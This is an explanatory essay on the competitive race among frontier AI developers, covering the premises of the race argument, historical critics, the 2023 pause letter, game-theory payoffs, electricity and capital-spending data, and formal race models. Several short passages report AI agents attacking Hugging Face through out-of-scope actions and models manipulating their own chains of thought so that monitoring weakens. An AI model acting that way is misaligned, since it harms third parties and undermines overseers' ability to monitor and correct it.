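# The race to build more powerful AI, and how its developers try to reflect and hold back

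## The argument that a race for more powerful machines goes wrong

In an artificial intelligence (AI) race, developers gain by having more capable AI than their rivals, so each has a reason to go faster than it otherwise would. The main competitors are the frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Politicians and commentators also use "race" to describe the rivalry between the United States and China.

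Many technologists think that such a race can go wrong even when nobody in it is reckless. Each developer responds sensibly to the others, and together they take risks that none of them would have taken alone. The argument has four premises:

1. Capability grows with scale, and being ahead pays. Scaling means making models more capable by training and running them with more computing power and data. Whoever has the most capable model attracts customers, investment and influence.
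2. Speed competes with checking. A developer that spends three more months testing a model gives its rivals those three months.
3. Much of the harm falls on others. Economists use the word externality for a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides.
4. No developer can safely stop alone. The one that stops loses its place, and somebody else builds the dangerous system anyway.

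The argument weakens a good deal if any one of these premises is false. If larger scale stopped bringing gains, developers would have little to race for. If checking took no time, the fastest developer could also be the most careful. If a developer bore all the harm itself, it would have selfish reasons for caution, and if stopping brought no loss, a worried developer could stop.

Past progress in AI supports the first premise fairly clearly. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that for at least a decade deep learning, the field's dominant method, has performed steadily better as it has been given more data and computing power. They add that a lead might be worth more in future than it is now, because if AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), a small lead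 could widen by itself. They also report doubts about this, since even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which take time however clever the machine is.

The evidence for the fourth premise is mostly testimony. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told the news agency AFP in February 2026 that he believes every chief executive of a main AI company "wants to disarm". *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that Russell thinks they cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake them and investors would throw them out. Russell is well placed, but this is one person's interpretation of other people's private wishes, so it is limited evidence.

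### Wiener, Weizenbaum and Joy

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set out part of this worry in a lecture in December 1959, long before today's AI companies existed. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the belief that a machine must stay under its makers' control because nothing can come out of it that they did not put in. His counterexample was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener granted that people could probably work out eventually why such a machine did what it did, but he warned that this might happen long after the machine had finished.

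Wiener argued that controlling a machine takes feedback as well as the power to stop it. People steer by seeing what is happening and correcting it. A patient with ataxia can have perfectly good muscles and still fall over, because no information arrives about where the limbs are. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine may be able to stop it but not know that he should until it is too late. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine that trains for nuclear war by playing a war game. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive.

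Wiener was writing about the speed of machines and said almost nothing about rivalry among the people who build them. He came closest in his final paragraph, where he rejected as naive the assumption that the faster people rush to use their new powers, the better. That gives half of the second premise, that understanding takes human time and nobody can shorten it at will. It does not explain why anyone would decline to take that time.

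Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked in 1976 whether some things should not be built. He had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist's side of a conversation, and was disturbed by how much people read into it. RAND's *A Computer and Its Man* summarises the thesis of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* as the claim that computers ought not to do certain things and researchers ought not to do certain kinds of research. He proposed two tests. The first was disgust, which he thought any civilised person would feel at coupling an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. The second was whether a project had "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects", a phrase Bruce Buchanan quoted in a 1976 review reposted by akito-fujita (2023).

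Irreversibility is the more useful of the two. In a passage that Rough Type's *Eliza's world* reproduces, Weizenbaum reasoned that once people have integrated a computer deeply enough into a structure, they can no longer remove it without wrecking the structure. Introducing a computer can therefore be a permanent commitment, even if nobody intended it to be.

The tests were a poor guide to what to renounce, though. Weizenbaum's own example of an application to avoid was speech recognition. A lecture slide from the University of St Andrews lists his reasons: it might cost too much even for a large hospital, the Navy might use it to command ships by voice, and someone might build machines to listen in on telephone calls. The fear about listening machines was reasonable, but the one about cost now looks outdated, and engineers built the technology anyway. The commentator Stephen Downes agrees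 that people should argue about the ethics of science, but he thinks the criteria are the weak part of Weizenbaum's case. The criteria also don't address what happens when one researcher renounces a project and another takes it up.

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, put that problem near the centre of his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, chiefly because their products might copy themselves. He noted that governments had developed the great weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, while companies were developing these new technologies under competitive pressure, for very large rewards, and with no profit in publicising the dangers. He also warned that a series of small steps, each sensible on its own, can add up to great power and great danger. Joy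 thought an arms race over these technologies was perhaps the greatest risk of all, because such races are so hard to end once they begin.

Joy took an example from the history of the atomic bomb. The United States started its project out of fear that Hitler would get the weapon first. After Germany surrendered, some of the physicists suggested stopping, but their leader, Robert Oppenheimer, argued for going on. Joy suspected that the project continued simply because it had momentum, with the first test only weeks away. If he was right, a race can continue after the rival that prompted it has been defeated, a possibility that none of the four premises fully covers.

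Joy also saw that ordinary remedies fit the third premise poorly. He cited a paper by David Forrest on strict liability, the legal rule that makes a developer pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. No developer could pay for the destruction of the biosphere. Forrest concluded that if a rule really made developers pay for the risk, nobody should develop nanotechnology. In practice a company can lose no more than it owns, so it pays nothing for harm beyond that amount.

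Joy's answer was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which the 1972 convention then built on. He knew that verification would be the hard part. He wrote that it gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and that commercial secrecy adds to the difficulty. The Soviet Union illustrated the problem when it signed the 1972 convention and secretly kept a large biological weapons programme going.

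*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply that appeared within weeks, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic and accused Joy of ignoring people who had thought about these questions for longer. Joy did wrongly expect the dangerous technologies of this century to require only knowledge, not large facilities. Frontier AI has so far needed enormous data centres that use a great deal of money and electricity, and in that respect it is more like the atomic bomb than a home-made virus. Outsiders can spot a data centre more easily than they can tell what is running inside it, and a finished model is a file that people can copy.

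### The pause letter of March 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, more than 1,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable (Silk, 2023, *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*). This standard puts the burden of proof on developers, whereas Weizenbaum and Joy had not settled who should bear it.

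The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too short and wanted an international treaty, enforced by air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. Other critics found a pause "not only vague, but also unfeasible". Silk complained that the people sounding the alarm had not explained how a chatbot leads to a catastrophe, while predictive policing and biased software were already doing harm. He also recalled that people in the 1920s and 1930s had called for moratoriums on research that threatened jobs, and that none took place. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google that spring to speak freely about the risks, expressed the fourth premise when he said he consoled himself for his life's work with the thought, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

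No frontier developer adopted the pause. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that during those months, in mid-2023, an internal project called RLSlow gave his team its first confidence that it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. He and a colleague stayed at the office that night, trying to take in that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves.

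The pause might not have affected this work even if OpenAI had observed it. It would have applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a research project can do a great deal without crossing that threshold. So the letter failed because nobody complied, and it may also have targeted the wrong activity. The signatories of a 2026 letter asked for "pacing" instead. One of them, Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still faster than today's.

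### Two kinds of game

Hinton's consolation and Russell's remark about disarming both describe people who would like AI development to go more slowly but can't make that happen. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has two different explanations for this.

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is how well A does and the second is how well B does. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, since they split the market and share the danger. A developer that holds back alone gets 1. In the first game, a developer that races alone gets 4.

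| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Now suppose racing is so dangerous that even a lone winner expects to be harmed. The payoff for racing alone is then only 2.5, and everything else stays the same.

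| Coordination game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too (3 against 2.5). If B races, A should still race (2 against 1). So the game has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A can expect 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p from holding back and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p from racing. With these numbers, holding back is better for A only if p is above two thirds.

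The two games need different remedies. In the coordination game, it may be enough for each developer to see quickly and reliably whether the other has slowed down, because that can raise p above two thirds. In the dilemma, A's expected payoff is 1 + 2p for holding back and 2 + 2p for racing, so racing stays 1 ahead however much A trusts B. Something therefore has to change the payoffs, such as a legal penalty that lowers a racer's payoff by more than 1.

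The third premise, externality, helps to determine which game the developers are in. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 before subtracting an expected damage of 1.5. If the racer bears the damage, it is left with 2.5 and restraint can hold. If the damage falls on the public instead, the racer keeps the full 4, and the result is a dilemma.

Beliefs about the danger matter in the same way. A developer that thinks the danger is small will see the payoffs in the first table, while a more frightened one will see those in the second. The unworried developer races whatever its rival does, and the frightened one, expecting this, does better to race as well, so one unworried developer is enough to make both race. We can't tell from Russell's testimony which game the companies are playing, because mutual restraint is better than mutual racing in both tables, and executives who all wish they could disarm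 together would fit either. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether a company would still hold back if it were certain that its rivals had, and its executives may not know that themselves.

### Reasons for pressing on

Developers have a case for building more powerful AI, and Pachocki makes it in his essay even though he is plainly alarmed. He dates OpenAI's commitment to scale to around 2017, when one research project after another improved with more computing power. The company then sought far more computing power than it had planned and focused its research on a few directions that could use it. It believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and to influence the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Pachocki doesn't think better algorithms offer an easy way around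 the need for computing power, because progress on them tends to go with access to it.

Keeping influence is a serious reason to stay in the race. A careful company that drops out leaves the field to others and has less say over how they behave. But every competitor can give the same reason, and all of them may be sincere. Pachocki more or less concedes this when discussing recursive self-improvement. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards it as the only way to remain at the frontier, then adds in the next paragraph that he does not mean that greatly accelerating the research is the right thing for the community to do collectively.

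He considers defence the strongest reason. AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is little time to use the best of them to secure critical systems before attackers exploit the same abilities. He expects that people will later need powerful, well-behaved AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent new kinds of protection.

Joy considered this idea in 2000 and rejected it. In response to a proposal for a kind of immune system against runaway nanotechnology, he argued that the shield could attack what it was meant to protect. He thought developing such shields would generally be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guard against. That seems too strong for cybersecurity, where a model that finds a hole in a program lets the program's owner close it permanently. But Joy's objection still applies to the broader version of the idea,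 in which the defender needs a more capable system than any attacker has, and each developer's defensive system is another one for the others to match. Pachocki acknowledges some of this. He warns against letting defence become an excuse for recklessness, and says that racing forward whatever the consequences seems absurd to anyone who has understood the stakes.

Governments have their own version of the argument, in which the alternative to racing is losing to a hostile power. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. If one country could gain lasting dominance this way, staying out would be a grave decision. Rendall and colleagues answer that at most one side can win and it might not be the United States, that a race could itself start a war, and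 that nobody wins if people lose control of the winning system. They also doubt that China is yet committed to racing to superintelligence. This doubt matters most for the argument, because a country that races against a rival who is not racing may prompt that rival to start.

Delaying AI also harms people. Pachocki hopes for new therapies and broad material abundance, and Hinton, despite his regrets, told interviewers that development should continue because of the "wonderful things" AI can do. People who would have lived if a treatment had come earlier are also harmed by someone else's decision, and an honest account of externalities has to include them.

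History partly supports the view that competition makes AI safer by itself, since customers pay for products they can rely on. Training models on people's ratings of their answers was an advance in alignment, the work of getting AI to do what people intend, and Pachocki calls it key to the first AI assistants. In that case the safer product was also the one that sold. But he distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment means that a model tries to accomplish the task in front of it, which he describes as extremely relevant in practice. Value alignment means that it holds to good principles in unfamiliar or adversarial situations, including when it believes nobody is watching. Customers notice within minutes when a model lacks goal alignment, but they may never have occasion to notice that it lacks value alignment, so competition may not reward developers for working on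 it.

The damage may fall on a third party rather than a customer. Markets are good at punishing a seller whose product fails the buyer, but much worse at punishing one whose product harms someone else. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Pachocki reports that the agents refrained from manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of their training.

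OpenAI's main way of checking its models has been to read their chains of thought, but Pachocki says this is working less and less well. The reasoning now mixes with communication and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes for voluntary slowdowns, rather than relying on the market or the other reasons for speed to settle the matter, until there are shared safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to.

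Because this comes from the person who directs research at a leading frontier developer, it is strong evidence that the second premise describes something real, but weaker evidence that anybody will act on it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* notes that the essay announces no immediate slowdown. The essay appeared three days after OpenAI released its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, it appeared on the same day as a company post reporting that OpenAI's researchers now get 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, an admiring but impatient commentary on the forum LessWrong, says the default plan at OpenAI and the other top labs is still to move quickly towards recursive self-improvement. It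 also quotes Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for self-improvement at OpenAI. He wrote that voluntary slowdowns are great, but that it is hard to rely on every developer to make them, and that without shared standards the only open question about the next incident is who causes it first.

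## What building bigger has cost so far

Some critics who do not fear losing control of AI still object to ever larger models because of the electricity, money and data they use, and because so few companies can afford to build them. People can already measure these effects, whereas the harms that worry Russell and Pachocki lie mostly in the future.

### The case against "bigger is better"

The criticism is older than ChatGPT. *Green AI* (2019) pointed out that researchers were enlarging their models much faster than performance was improving. It acknowledged that extra spending still brought gains, though smaller and smaller ones, and left open whether they would ever stop. The Next Web's *How the ‘bigger is better’ mentality is damaging AI research* (2019) estimated that training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, would cost between about $250,000 and $820,000 in computing power.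 Such costs were making research labs dependent on Google and Microsoft, and the article suggested that these backers might lose patience and push the labs towards quick commercial returns. The labs have remained dependent, but the backers have since spent vastly more.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked how big is too big for a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. They wanted developers to weigh the environmental and financial costs first, and to choose their training data carefully instead of taking everything on the web. They also warned that ever larger datasets bring "documentation debt", in which developers collect text faster than anyone can record what is in it. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Timnit Gebru, then co-director of its ethics team, after she refused to take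 her name off the paper. If that account is right, a company paying for large models could also discourage criticism of them, though this is a single case.

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) make the fullest case in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*. They accept that scale is sometimes useful, but reject the stronger beliefs that scale is what drives improvement and that every interesting problem needs a large model.

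They dispute the first belief with plots of performance against model size, memory or training time for six kinds of task, including outlining organs in medical scans, detecting objects in photographs and answering language questions. Performance tended to level off as scale increased. On a public leaderboard of language models, performance varied as much among models of similar size as among models of different sizes. They also cite Thompson and colleagues, who extrapolated from 1,527 research papers that cutting the error rate to 5% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, would take 567 times more computing power.

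The levelling-off is weaker evidence than it looks, because a test score cannot go above 100% and so must flatten out once models get good at the test. Small gains near the top can still matter a lot, since going from 98% to 99% correct halves the number of mistakes. The curves do show that greater size stops improving results on many particular tasks, but not that the most capable general models have stopped benefiting from it. Rendall and colleagues observed steady gains over at least a decade, which suggests otherwise.

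The second half of the case is more convincing. A study that Varoquaux and colleagues cite found that deep learning was no better at predicting who will have seizures after epilepsy surgery than logistic regression, a simple statistical method that runs on any laptop. For data in tables, which is what most businesses have, older methods based on decision trees give better predictions than neural networks and train faster. A robot that can serve dishes relies on a 22-megabyte image-recognition model from 2016. But frontier developers compete for customers whose tasks still benefit from a more capable model, so the many tasks that don't need one give them no reason to slow down.

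Scale also affects what researchers study. Reviewers of scientific papers ask for experiments on large models that most university labs can't afford, so the labs need a company to lend them computing power. Large models aren't needed for some important questions, such as how to make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. Varoquaux and colleagues want researchers to compare every large system with simpler ones, report the energy and computing power they used, and stop demanding experiments more costly than those already done. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes that scaling should be neither the default nor always discouraged. These norms could change what universities work on, but they would have less effect on companies, which don't need a reviewer's approval to train a model.

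### Electricity

Data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. AI-focused data centres used 50% more. World electricity demand rose by only 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

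These growth rates allow a rough estimate of AI's share. Data centres as a whole used about 70 TWh more than the year before. After 50% growth, the increase is a third of the new total, so if AI-focused data centres accounted for all 70 TWh, they used about 210 TWh in 2025, or 44% of what all data centres used. That is an upper limit, unless the other data centres used less than before. If the others grew by 10%, the AI-focused ones used only about 110 TWh. Neither figure is exactly AI's share, because ordinary data centres run some AI too.

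AI still uses a fairly small share of the world's electricity. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reported that industry, household appliances and commercial buildings remained the main sources of growth in demand in 2025. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand, and to cause about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions in 2035.

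Critics have sometimes relied on forecasts that proved too high. Varoquaux and colleagues cited an earlier IEA estimate that data centres and AI would use more than 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2026. That looks very unlikely given that use was 485 TWh in 2025, even if the two figures don't count exactly the same things.

The effects are easier to see locally. A large data centre is built quickly and draws its power in one place, so the local grid may need new power lines and power stations. The IEA says this could raise electricity prices in some places, though where there is spare supply a new customer can lower them by sharing the fixed costs. Households that pay more for electricity because a developer has moved in nearby are bearing an externality, which regulators know how to correct by charging the data centre for the upgrade.

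The largest sites are growing faster than data centres in general. The IEA, which tracks construction by satellite, found that the capacity of "AI factories", advanced data centres designed specifically for AI, more than tripled within 18 months, doubling about every 11 months. The electrical power per AI server rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator, increased elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold increase by 2027. The computing performance of these sites should be growing faster than their power, since each new generation of chips does more work for the same electricity.

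### Spending, and who can afford it

Listed companies have to publish what they spend on buildings, machinery and other lasting assets, so their capital spending is better documented than their electricity use. Using the company figures, Fitzgerald (2026) found in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They spent $410 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. Fitzgerald also compared each company's January forecast of its 2026 spending with its October forecast.

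| Company | Expected in January 2026 | Expected in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Other published totals are higher mainly because they count more companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives as much as $828 billion for five companies, and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* forecasts $957 billion for nine, four of them Chinese.

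Spending has grown faster than the amount of equipment because equipment has become more expensive. Mint reports that a shortage has sharply raised the price of memory chips, and Meta raised its spending forecast partly because components cost more, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Some of the money also goes to things other than AI.

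Even these very rich companies now need outside money. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* draws on filings from the same four companies and Oracle, which builds data centres for other companies. In their latest quarter, the five together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations generated in cash. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash.

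The five companies have also promised to spend much more. In October 2026, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan put their future commitments to lease and buy at over $3 trillion, with some of Meta's leases running for up to 30 years. The newspaper warned that the companies report these commitments differently and that not all of the money is for data centres. Still, a company that must pay for a data centre for decades has a strong reason to keep it busy, so slowing down will be more expensive later than it is now.

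Few organisations can afford to train large models. In 2019 a bill of less than a million dollars already seemed a barrier to research. Varoquaux and colleagues put the cost of training a large model at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, when a single top-end Nvidia chip cost up to $40,000. Such costs exclude nearly all universities. Start-ups can take part, but largely on the terms of the companies that rent out computing power. Three large cloud companies provided two thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023, and start-ups often paid 80 to 90% of their early funding back to cloud providers.

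Those figures are a few years old, and the leading start-ups have since become enormous themselves. Business Standard reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was considering raising money at a valuation of more than $900 billion. But Amazon had invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Oracle builds data centres for OpenAI, as International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* describes. So a new frontier developer seems to need either a giant cloud business or a deal with a company that has one.

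The Chinese company DeepSeek is a partial exception. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) suggests that American restrictions on chip exports may have forced DeepSeek's developers to get more out of weaker hardware. DeepSeek lowered the cost of large models, but its V3 model still has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training.

Varoquaux and colleagues worry most about how this concentration affects decisions. In 2024 OpenAI softened its ban on military uses of its products, which they connect to its need for revenue and its ties with Microsoft. The public had no say in the change, and even people who think the new policy is reasonable may find it odd that so few people decided it. Concentration might help with restraint, though, because a handful of companies can watch one another more easily than hundreds could.

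### Cheaper tasks and more of them

The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. A simple text query now typically uses less electricity than a television does in the same time. If such queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use today.

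Smaller models are also catching up with larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a blog post about a paper by the AI researcher Sara Hooker, gives two examples. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker found that this trend was systematic across two years of entries to a public leaderboard.

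This helps both sides of the argument. It supports the critics' claim that good methods can matter more than size, but it also means that ordinary users don't have to pay ever more for a model that is good enough. Parameters are also only one measure of scale. A small model may still have had a large training run if its developers used far more data than they did for an older, larger one.

Developers have to keep advancing even as costs fall, because falling costs make each lead temporary. Customers who wait a year or two can buy today's best performance cheaply, and a developer that falls behind will find others selling what it had hoped to sell.

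Making tasks more efficient can also increase total resource use. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. When the extra use cancels only part of the saving, they call it the rebound effect. Varoquaux and colleagues cite AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made deep learning famous, as an example. AlexNet showed that a few graphics chips could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors. That might have put AI training within everyone's reach, but later developers used far more graphics chips for far longer, and training recent language models takes millions of chip-hours.

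A hypothetical company shows the arithmetic. It runs 1 million AI tasks a day at 10 cents each and spends $100,000. Better chips and software then cut the cost per task fivefold, to 2 cents, while the number of tasks rises tenfold, to 10 million:

- Before: 1,000,000 × $0.10 = $100,000 a day
- After: 10,000,000 × $0.02 = $200,000 a day

Spending doubles, because 10 ÷ 5 = 2. It would have fallen only if the number of tasks had risen less than fivefold.

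Efficiency may not have caused the increase. If the company added the 9 million tasks only because they had become cheap, efficiency doubled its spending. If it would have run all 10 million even at the old price, it would have spent $1 million a day, so efficiency saved it $800,000. The two totals are the same in either case, so we can't use them to work out how much of the growth is a rebound.

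The IEA's figures show the same pattern. If energy per task fell tenfold while AI-focused data centres used 1.5 times as much electricity, they did about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of the old kind. This estimate is rough because some of the electricity goes to training new models. The large AI providers reported only three times as many active users, so most of the growth must have come from something else. Heavier use explains a good part of it, because making a video or having an AI agent do a long job can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that its models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens (pieces of text) a minute, four times as many as a year before, according to the Israeli news site ynet.

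### Rivalry or demand

All these figures measure the side effects of scale. They don't show how much companies build out of fear of rivals and how much to meet customer demand. A company with no competitors would also build data centres if enough people wanted its product.

There is plenty of evidence of demand. In October 2025 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that she had expected the company's capacity to catch up with demand but it had not, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Microsoft test investors with AI-fueled spending surge*. By April 2026 Google's cloud business had over $460 billion of contracted work still to deliver. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July 2026, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

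Meta fits this explanation less well. It has no cloud business to rent out spare computing power, though it does use AI to rank posts and target advertisements. When it raised its spending forecast in April 2026, Mark Zuckerberg admitted that it lacked "a very precise plan" for developing each AI product. Lee Sustar, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave an explanation that sounds more like a race. He thought the big companies keep making these bets because the payoff from leading in AI seems so high.

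Demand is also hard to separate from rivalry in company accounts. When OpenAI rents a data centre from Oracle, Oracle records the contract as demand, although OpenAI may want the capacity mainly to stay ahead of Anthropic and Google. A cloud company can therefore truthfully say that it is only serving its customers, even if some of them are racing each other.

If one of the large companies cut its spending and its rivals then did the same, although their own customers were ordering as much as before, that would suggest the rivals had been spending partly to match it. The cause might still be hard to identify, since investors could turn against all of these companies at once. In a Bank of America survey that PYMNTS reported in November 2026, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest data-centre builders to announce a cut within six months.

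## Mathematical models of competing developers

A mathematical model can separate rivalry from demand, which company accounts can't, because the modeler specifies what the developers want and know. The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game model a single choice between racing and holding back. In larger models, developers choose how much safety to give up, when to stop, and whether to believe their rivals. These models can show what would make self-interested developers speed up or slow down if the assumptions hold, but not that a real race is dangerous, since the danger is one of the assumptions.

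### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

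A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This sounds odd, but the authors thought it close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If all the teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε:

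- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team gains εse/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. This costs it ε/n.

Teams cut safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss. This happens at a safety level of s = μ/(en), where μ is the importance of skill in the race, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. If μ/(en) is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Danger therefore rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important, because cutting corners then gains a team little.

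Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
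| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, outcomes are worse when teams know more about how strong they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. When every team knows all of this, the strongest always wins, but it keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 over the runner-up leaves it with a safety level of 0.3, so the closer the race, the less safety the winner keeps.

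There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Letting teams know each other's capabilities can also make the race safer when μ and enmity are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities and 78% if each knows only its own.

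The practical advice that followed was to build trust between groups and encourage them to merge. A later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues has a similar implication. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it as showing that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the harmful information is about rivals' capabilities, not their caution. Each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can respond to a rival slowing down. The result is therefore a poor argument against letting developers check whether their rivals are holding back.

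### Copying the winners

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread because others copy the players who do well. In every round of the race a team either follows safety precautions or ignores them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) gives the results for teams that always do one or the other. If careless teams advance v times as fast as careful ones, and carelessness leads to disaster with probability p, there are two thresholds, 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v). For v = 2 they are 50% and 83%:

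- Below 50%, carelessness is better for the group as a whole, and it spreads.
- Between 50% and 83%, the group would do better if everyone were careful, but carelessness still spreads.
- Above 83%, care is better for the group, and it spreads without any help.

Only the middle band of risk needs a regulator. Those who favour speed are right that, when the risk is low, punishing every careless team would block worthwhile progress. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that, for this reason, unconditional sanctions can lower social welfare in a short race.

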